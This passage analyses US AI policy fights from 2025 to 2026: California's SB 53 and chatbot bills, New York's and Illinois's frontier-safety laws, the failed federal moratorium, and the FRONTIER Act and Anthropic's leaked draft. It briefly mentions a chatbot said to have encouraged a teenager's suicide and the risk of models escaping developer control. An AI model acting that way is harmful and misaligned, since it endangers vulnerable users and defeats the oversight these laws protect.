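| SB 243 | Children's chatbots | Companies disclose that a chatbot is AI and have a procedure for users who talk of suicide | Signed |

California's labour federation sponsored SB 7. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted on it and SB 53 on the same day, 16 July. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) lists three Republicans as voting against SB 7. One of them, vice chair Diane Dixon, voted for SB 53, which nobody voted against. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October, objecting that it would burden any business that used even harmless software.

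Paediatricians, religious organisations and technology groups backed AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support*. Newsom said he shared the bill's aim but feared that its restrictions would amount to a complete ban on chatbots for minors. He instead signed SB 243, which Common Sense Media had stopped supporting after late amendments weakened it.

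SB 53 is unlikely to have taken SB 7's place, though a union leader could reasonably resent having supported the safety groups' bill and lost her own. A governor can sign any number of bills, and the labour federation would hardly have stayed on SB 53's list of supporters if it had thought the two were competing. A year earlier, Newsom had done the reverse, signing bills on deepfakes and performers' likenesses and vetoing the one on catastrophic risk. If he generally preferred one camp's causes, he should have favoured the same camp both times.

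The requirements the bills placed on business explain the results better. SB 53 applied to a handful of companies and mostly required them to publish things that several already published. SB 7 would have applied to employers across the economy. The two chatbot bills are the most useful comparison because they concerned the same children and products. Newsom signed the one that required disclosure and precautions, and vetoed the one that could have taken products away from minors. SB 1047, which included audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models, would also have limited what companies could sell.

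Frontier safety advocates could still have won indirectly at the other groups' expense. A governor who has signed a famous AI safety law can point to it when unions or parents accuse him of siding with the industry, so vetoing their bills is less politically risky. Only Newsom and his advisers would know whether that influenced him.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored it, and Bores later ran for Congress. Like SB 53, the bill required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gave them 72 hours to report rather than SB 53's 15 days. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

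Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. Revanur argued that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent. That seems right, but California's law also gave the industry and the governor a weaker text to insist on in New York.

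In Illinois, the sharpest public split was between companies. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined two camps' demands by requiring safety plans and incident reports and making developers liable for serious harm to children. The law professor Gabriel Weil called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

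A third bill, SB 315, got through instead. It passed the Illinois House unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. It requires the same kinds of disclosure as the California and New York laws and adds the audits that Wiener had cut from SB 53. An outside auditor has to check whether a developer follows its own safety policies. The audits make it harder for a company to break its promises, but a company that promised little could still pass.

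OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, supported it only after the vote.

The Illinois vote suggests that the leading developers' position matters more than whether a bill includes audits, but AI had also become a much bigger public issue by 2026, which could have influenced both the companies and the legislators. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the laws in all three states, told Transformer that in negotiations over federal preemption, advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books." Safety groups also had more to lose from preemption than before, because until SB 53 most of the state laws at risk had been other groups'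 work.

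## The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws

Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US Senate considered a plan to stop states from enforcing laws like it. The plan began in the House of Representatives as a ten-year ban. Senators turned it into a condition on broadband grants, then voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

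### A ban inside a budget bill

On 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the ban to Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, the ban would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covers software that scores or ranks people, such as tools for screening tenants. Poynter (2025) noted an exemption for laws that make AI easier to buy and use. The ban came with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

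Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the provision the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The companies argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American firms in competing with China.

The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *House Budget Reconciliation Package Passes by One Vote* (2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the bill contained the ban and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

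Republicans were using reconciliation, the budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The Byrd Rule bars from such bills any provision that doesn't affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws costs the government nothing. So in June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on a $42.45 billion programme of broadband grants. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil calling the new spending "a fig leaf".

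The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that Cruz could attach the condition only to $500 million of new money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*. Split equally among the programme's 56 states and territories, that is about $9 million each, which some states might have given up to keep their AI laws.

Opponents replied that the older grants were still at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from a state that broke the moratorium. The clause did not distinguish old money from new, so a state that accepted a few million dollars could have lost its entire broadband grant. They also thought companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws. A later draft fixed most of the problems with the older grants, according to the Center for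 American Progress. By then, the dispute had given senators a reason to oppose the moratorium even if they had no view on AI.

### What the opponents stood to lose

The moratorium would have stopped state officials from enforcing their own AI laws. Forty attorneys general objected, as did 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors sent a letter that praised Trump's bill but rejected the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she also worried about timing. Her legislature had just passed AI laws to protect children, but it meets every two years and could not have responded to the moratorium until its next session.

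Child-safety campaigners feared losing state rules on chatbots and social media. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says encouraged him. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice.

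Unions wanted to preserve states' power to pass new laws. The dockworkers' union, which represents more than 40,000 people, wanted states to remain free to protect workers from automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals. Civil rights and privacy groups were defending existing laws. Fight for the Future warned in *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* that the moratorium could undo bans on facial recognition, as well as rules in Colorado and California on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment.

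Safety groups had won few state laws, since California was still debating SB 53 and New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act. But the moratorium would have stopped the legislatures most likely to pass their bills from doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress against it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a new group led by the conservative campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, planned advertisements reminding conservatives of Cruz's own past alarm about AI "going rogue".

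Many populist conservatives opposed the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed technology companies had silenced them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they did not trust Washington to restrain those companies. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to phone their senators. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, also opposed it, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*.

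### The Cruz and Blackburn compromise

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Four of them openly opposed the moratorium: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. With all 47 Democrats, they had the 51 votes needed to remove it. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Cruz therefore had good reason to make Blackburn an offer, though the opponents might have found another Republican, since Susan Collins of Maine later backed the removal.

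The two senators announced a deal on Sunday 29 June.

| | House version, May | Senate version, June | Compromise, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| Effect on states | Could not enforce AI laws | Had to suspend AI laws to receive certain broadband money | Had to suspend AI laws to receive the new $500 million |
| Child-safety and artists' laws | No specific exemption | No specific exemption | Exempt if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

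Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act in Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

The exemption had a serious flaw. Shortly before ten that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text. They argued that the "burden" condition applied to every law on the exempt list. The ELVIS Act affects almost nobody except AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden on AI disproportionate. Even if the courts eventually upheld the Act, Tennessee would first have to defend it against lawsuits. But in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, described the exemptions as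 real concessions that Blackburn had won.

On Monday advocates sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and more than 130 organisations signed a letter making the same argument. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text without its input. In statements collected by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, a songwriters' group said that any moratorium would weaken protection for creators, and some others said it would weaken protection for their own interests.

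Bannon and Davis were pressing Blackburn at the same time. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. The two men privately offered Blackburn their support if she abandoned the deal. She asked Cruz to remove the "burden" condition and withdrew when he refused, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The Senate reached the issue in the early hours of Tuesday 1 July, during a long series of votes on amendments. Cruz told colleagues that the deal would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on China, Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups" (Congressional Record, 2025), but did not mention the Republican governors or Bannon.

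Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the moratorium by a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's whole bill, was the only senator to vote against removal.

The 99 to 1 vote to remove Cruz's provision is a poor measure of how many senators had opposed it, because Cruz also voted to remove it. A day earlier, he and many others had expected the five-year version to pass. Once he gave up on it, Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular measure that was certain to lose.

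### Why the moratorium failed

Under the compromise, child-safety groups and musicians could have saved their own laws by abandoning everyone else's. They rejected it, and a senator whose vote mattered changed sides within about a day. That timing makes this stronger evidence than most cases that a united coalition can be powerful. The coalition's variety is also consistent with the research on diverse alliances, since a Republican senator could not dismiss Bannon, 17 Republican governors and Common Sense Media as one interest group.

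But the case does not show that these groups would have refused an exemption that reliably protected their laws. If the lawyers were right about the exemption, child-safety groups and musicians who accepted it would have abandoned their allies and still risked losing their own laws. Even a group willing to abandon its allies for a secure exemption therefore had reason to oppose this one. The songwriters' objection to any moratorium suggests that some would have refused even a secure exemption, but nobody offered them better wording.

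It is also hard to separate the advocates' influence from senators' defence of state powers. When Blackburn explained her reversal on the Senate floor, she began with governors, state legislators and attorneys general, who would have fought for their own authority even without advocacy groups. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws. Yet despite concern for state powers, Blackburn had agreed on Sunday to suspend many of them for five years. By Monday night, advocates had helped to weaken her confidence that the laws she cared about would survive and to increase the pressure on her from the right.

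Senate procedure helped both supporters and opponents of the moratorium. Reconciliation let Cruz try to pass it without the Democratic votes an ordinary bill would have needed. But the Byrd Rule shrank the penalty for states that kept their laws, and the open amendment process gave opponents a separate vote on the moratorium. If party leaders had settled the text in private and allowed a vote only on the complete bill, Republicans would have had to reject Trump's tax cuts to stop the moratorium.

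Division among Republicans was the most important condition for the moratorium's defeat. Democrats opposed the moratorium but were in the minority, so they could not have removed it alone. White House adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported it, but Trump made no specific public statement about it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. A public demand from the president might have kept enough Republicans from opposing it. The advocates' quick attack on the exemption is the most plausible reason Cruz could not repair the split with a compromise.

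The victory may have hurt the groups that stood firm. Leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with Blackburn, and IAPP judged that the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act had become much less likely to advance. Child-safety groups and performers, who wanted those bills, kept their state laws but may have lost goodwill they needed for federal ones.

### The second attempt and the executive order

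In November 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. A draft executive order leaked the same month. Trump was also threatening to sue states that passed AI laws and to cut off their federal funding, according to UnHerd (2025).

In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht thought the draft order was mainly meant to push Congress into acting. Opponents of preemption could wait, because they were happy for states to be able to regulate while Congress did nothing. An order that threatened this arrangement would make waiting less attractive. Leicht suspected this was also why somebody had leaked the draft before Congress had agreed on a text.

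Supporters of preemption disagreed about what to offer in return for it. In the summer, many had attacked state regulation itself. By November, they were promising a federal framework to replace it, and even some of the strongest opponents of regulation admitted that Congress would not override state laws without one. But preemption's supporters had not published a framework that wavering Republicans could back. Leicht favoured exchanging preemption for narrow rules on frontier models, an idea that became central to the federal bills of 2026.

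The AI companies were divided too. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly criticised the summer moratorium, which reportedly annoyed the White House. The advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, announced a $10 million campaign for preemption, while supporters of regulation were organising rival super PACs, likely with money from Anthropic employees (Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* described both efforts). Most of the leading developers said little in public, which made it harder for lawmakers to know what the industry would accept.

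The opposition was as broad as before. It included Bannon, Hawley, Paul, the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas, and the more than 250 organisations that signed Demand Progress's letter. In December, congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. This defeat is weaker evidence of the coalition's power than the one in July, because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats alone could have blocked it.

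Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. The order also called for Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. That exemption would again give child-safety groups less reason to help other groups defend their state laws.

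An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade judges that a particular law was invalid or persuade Congress to override it. States could keep enforcing their laws in the meantime, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant might discourage legislators from passing new ones.

### Why blocking a law takes less agreement than writing one

The amendment that removed the moratorium read, in full, "Strike section 40012." Senators could vote for it without agreeing on why, or on what should happen next. Paxton wanted light regulation that left room for innovation. Senator John Cornyn of Texas was worried about his state's new AI law but doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology. Bannon wanted to restrain the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more regulation than the other three. All four could accept the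 amendment because it left existing laws in place.

To write a federal AI law, Congress would have to answer five questions that the amendment avoided: which systems the law covers, what companies must do, who enforces it, whether injured people can sue and whether states can go further. If each member of a coalition had a 90 percent chance of accepting each answer, independently of the others, only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) would be expected to accept the whole law. Real coalitions can bargain, and a member may accept one bad answer in return for a good one, but every added question gives somebody another reason to leave.

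After the July vote, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." She thought agreeing on what they did want was harder.

Congressional rules also make it easier to block a bill than to pass one. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and then the president has to sign it. Opponents need to stop it at only one stage. But their victory lasts only until the next attempt, which in this case came within five months.

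Leicht also argued that growing public anger about AI makes preemption harder to pass but does not necessarily help safety groups pass rules on frontier models. Politicians who want to respond to that anger can choose from many laws that are more popular, on subjects such as children and jobs.

Some populists who helped defeat the moratorium have since called for federal regulation of AI models. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Safety groups could support the proposal, but it would do little for a musician whose voice someone had copied. It would also require a much larger federal role than Cornyn seemed ready to accept.

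Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation is more hopeful about passing laws. He points to the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in the spring of 2025 with support from both parties. The act makes it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove them. It shows Congress can act on AI, but it dealt with one specific harm that almost nobody was willing to defend.

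## The 2026 federal bills and the offer to trade state laws for safety rules

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against preemption in July 2025, supporters of preemption needed to offer something in return for it. That October, two policy writers proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, as the industry wanted, and also impose safety rules on frontier models. Members of Congress drafted their own versions in 2026. Safety groups were among the first to object, although they stood to gain the most from such an exchange.

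### The preemption deal

Dean Ball published his version of the trade first, in the same month that he refused to sign the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Much of what it offered safety groups was a national version of SB 53, California's new disclosure law. A week later, Leicht supported the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but thought the offer was too small, because safety groups did not expect to lose SB 53 and were unlikely to risk their alliances for a federal copy of it. He suggested adding at least light testing of models before release or basic rules for the companies that develop them.

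The preemption would be broader than the safety rules. It would override state laws on frontier models and on some other subjects where companies feared having to follow many different rules. Leicht also wanted safety groups to promise not to add provisions on present harms, because each addition would make the deal less attractive to accelerationists. Groups concerned with those harms could therefore lose state laws and get nothing in return, though they could ask the next Congress for new legislation.

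He expected the negotiations to start in private. Safety groups with close ties to unions or child-safety campaigners would never have to endorse the deal. They could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while letting congressional offices know they would not fight it.

Leicht recalled in *A Coalition For The Future* that the idea already dominated private conversations at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI researchers and policy specialists from opposing camps. Most of the people he spoke to would have put the deal into law if they could. But many had fought each other over SB 1047, and each camp suspected the other of planning to cheat it.

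### Why Leicht thought safety groups should bargain early

Leicht's argument depends on which AI issues voters notice. By late 2025 they had begun to worry about AI's effects on jobs and children, but not about anything closely related to frontier safety. Politicians would respond to these worries. He thought this would strengthen safety groups against accelerationists, since a public that dislikes AI tends to favour regulation. But unions, parents' groups and populist politicians would take over the debate, making both camps less important, and safety groups could lose influence within their own coalition.

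He then argued that the coalition that had blocked the moratorium could not be counted on to pass rules on frontier models. If Congress is willing to pass a jobs bill, a union can ask for that without also asking for testing of advanced systems.

Leicht thought that if safety groups instead attached their own clause to a popular bill, it would be easy to remove. If a child-safety bill were close to passing and an important senator would support it only without a section on testing frontier models, the child-safety groups would have to risk their own bill to save a section they had never asked for. Leicht also expected Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, to concentrate on such clauses, since attacking popular protections for children would be riskier.

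He therefore concluded that safety groups should bargain while they still had influence, preferably before the November 2026 midterm elections. He expected AI to have become a more partisan issue by the time the new Congress took office on 3 January 2027. He thought even a failed negotiation would help, because it would show accelerationists that safety groups did not oppose every kind of preemption.

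The weakest step in the argument is the claim that sponsors can drop clauses, because it also applies to the deal. If sponsors can drop a testing requirement from a child-safety bill, they can drop one from a preemption bill too, which is how civil rights groups lost their protections in the 2024 privacy bill. As a safeguard, Leicht proposed that safety groups make no public commitment until the deal looked likely to pass. That would protect their reputation if the talks failed early, but would not prevent a late change to the text.

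### The case against the deal

Many safety advocates objected that the deal would betray their allies. Unions, musicians and civil rights groups had just helped defeat the moratorium, and the deal would have overridden some of their laws without giving them anything. Leicht accepted that safety groups' standing in the coalition would suffer if people learned they had negotiated and the deal then collapsed, but he answered that "coalitionary cohesion alone doesn't buy policy wins". That cohesion had just helped prevent a serious loss, however, and a safety group that deserted its allies might have to face the next preemption attempt without them.

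State laws are also the advocates' main source of leverage, as Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project argued. Companies want a federal law largely to avoid following different rules in every state, and stricter state laws make them want it more. Once Congress overrides those laws, companies have less reason to agree to anything else. An advocate who accepts preemption therefore needs to get every important safety rule into the same bill.

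States can also try different approaches at once. Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures find ideas a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum rules on the risks it is best placed to handle, including threats to human existence, and let states go further. The libertarian Cato Institute disagrees. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) writes that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces them.

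The remaining objection was that supporters of regulation would get a better offer from Congress if they waited, because voters were becoming more worried about AI and states were passing stronger laws. A week after his original proposal, Leicht wrote in *The Devil You Know* that some accelerationists asked why they should compromise when they held "all the cards", while safety advocates hoped that the technology executives and investors around President Trump would soon lose their influence. He warned both sides that populists who understood the technology less well would probably replace those executives and investors.

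Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI doubted that either side's willingness to make a deal would be enough. Under ordinary Senate rules, Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to pass preemption, so they would have to offer terms some Democrats could accept. The lawyers thought the opportunity would most likely come to nothing, because Congress was too polarised and the interest groups wanted incompatible things.

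### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. A discussion draft lets sponsors collect comments before they formally introduce a bill.

The draft's safety rules resembled SB 53 but were tougher. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. Outside auditors would examine the leading developers twice a year. The draft would also strengthen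 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Laws on how people use AI would survive. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but state legislatures could not set stricter ones during the three years.

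Safety groups rejected the draft at once. Earlier that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that its protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

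Unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats also came out against the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ten days after the draft's release, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted that industry groups opposed it too. Even with safety groups' support, the draft would still have faced this other opposition.

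Part of the dispute was about how much the preemption clause covered. The Demand Progress letter opposing the draft listed laws on performers' voices and driverless cars among those at risk, although the draft exempted laws on the use of AI. A law on use can also affect development. If a state requires hiring software to be free of bias, for example, a company might have to train its model differently to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. The sponsors could have reduced this risk with clearer wording, but that would not have satisfied Carson or Steinhauser, who objected to preemption itself.

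In July, Leicht criticised the safety groups in *The Flood*. He wrote that ARI's advertisements left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thought such attacks could deter politicians who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the coalition on privacy, copyright or other technology rules. By his account, the groups had bet that later offers would be better and that they needed to keep the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. He considered both bets reasonable despite their drawbacks.

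Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The damage he described is therefore mostly to future bills, which makes it hard to check. Trahan, at least, stayed with the subject, and by November she was calling for "floor preemption" instead. She may have been responding to the advertisements, her Democratic colleagues or the incidents of that summer.

### The FRONTIER Act and a change in who would pay

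On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the frontier model rules as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. Developers' duties under the bill increase with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

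The bill would still preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but it would explicitly spare child-safety laws and several other kinds. In October 2025, Leicht had proposed giving up state laws on a range of subjects, many of which mattered more to other groups than to safety groups. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, safety groups would mainly give up laws they had won themselves.

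Accusations of betrayal should therefore have less force against the FRONTIER Act than against the original deal, but the argument about leverage has more force, because safety groups would be giving up their own bargaining position. A narrower preemption clause also offers less to companies that mainly want relief from state rules on hiring software or chatbots. Unions have less reason to be enthusiastic about a bill focused on frontier models than about the June draft, which also covered AI's effects on workers.

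### What twenty organisations told the Senate

Senators were negotiating their own bill by September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year but reported disagreement over how far it should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate's leaders during these talks, on 16 September.

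They demanded binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The letter on ARI's website describes these as the minimum its signatories would expect from a federal framework.

The FRONTIER Act met only some of these demands. It required independent audits, but it overrode the state laws that the signatories wanted to keep. The signatories also wanted binding government standards, whereas SB 53 and the June draft had let developers decide much of what their safety frameworks contained. Twenty organisations were in effect refusing the preemption deal and offering the industry nothing in exchange for tougher rules.

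The language on risk was unusual for such a varied group. The letter said that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Only about a third of the signatories were safety groups. The others included Consumer Reports, the good-government groups Common Cause and Issue One, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Common Sense Media signed even though its own main cause, new rules on children's chatbots, was listed among "other important measures" outside the letter's three demands.

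This counts against Leicht's claim that such organisations had no good reason to support a policy aimed at frontier risk. But the third demand gave each of them a separate reason to sign, since a floor would protect state laws on many subjects, and signing required very little of them. It would be stronger evidence if Common Sense Media opposed a good child-safety bill because its sponsors had removed the audits of frontier models.

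No trade union or artists' organisation signed, and neither did the Leadership Conference, the American Civil Liberties Union or EPIC. The letter does not mention discrimination, lost jobs, copyright or data centres. It may omit these subjects to keep the demands short, or because the signatories would have disagreed about them. Absence from the list is poor evidence of hostility. Randi Weingarten, for instance, warned about rogue AI that same month, but her teachers' union did not sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not sign either, although its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed as an individual.

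### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, safety groups quarrelled with Anthropic, the AI company whose public positions were closest to theirs. It had endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 and had given money to the political network connected to ARI. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for rigorous testing of frontier models. He wrote that if a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

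On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

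Anthropic's draft took its numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers that a company has to assess and report. The draft also used them to limit when the government could act. A company can fairly easily describe how it would prevent a disaster that might kill 51 people, but an official may find it very hard to prove that one is imminent. Amodei's essay had suggested keeping a model off the market until it met a safety standard, whereas the draft let a model stay on the market until Commerce won in court.

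The preemption wording caused a separate argument. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI but not those on child safety. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", concluded that courts might find it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

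Critics also objected that evaluators would register with Commerce but need no licence, and could take payment from the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Calvin noted that the draft would require judges to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it available. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least let federal regulators update their own. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

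An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, saying it represented the framework the company had promoted since June and calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave a fuller reply, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length.

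Cimino wrote that Anthropic had turned its ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see how they might look. He said Congress should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". According to Cimino, Anthropic would revise the wording to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law unless it also limited regulation, so somebody had to address preemption.

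He compared the court process for blocking models to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He said it would leave the government's national security powers in place. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds but did not propose new ones.

Mowshowitz thought Cimino's workplace comparison failed because an unsafe factory can't cause a permanent loss of human control. He wanted the government to be able to remove a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. Officials could abuse this power, as Anthropic had reason to fear after its disputes with the Trump administration. Mowshowitz took that danger seriously but accused the company of putting its business interests first. He also pointed out that workplace safety law lets a judge issue an emergency order without notifying the employer, so even Cimino's example allows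 very fast action.

Amodei gave a different account on 7 December. He said that staff had gone beyond what the company intended and had made mistakes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported. He added that congressional offices had requested the text, which he did not regard as a full bill and had never read. His claim about the requests matches Cimino's statement, but his account is harder to reconcile with the company's first response, which presented the draft as its considered policy.

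Anthropic is a company with products to sell, so its quarrel with safety groups only partly counts as infighting. The criticism led the company to promise changes within four days of the leak, but the draft was only a proposal that no member of Congress had introduced as a bill. Hashim feared that a weak bill with Anthropic's name on it would give legislators an excuse to reject a stronger one. There is no sign so far that any member of Congress has used the draft that way.

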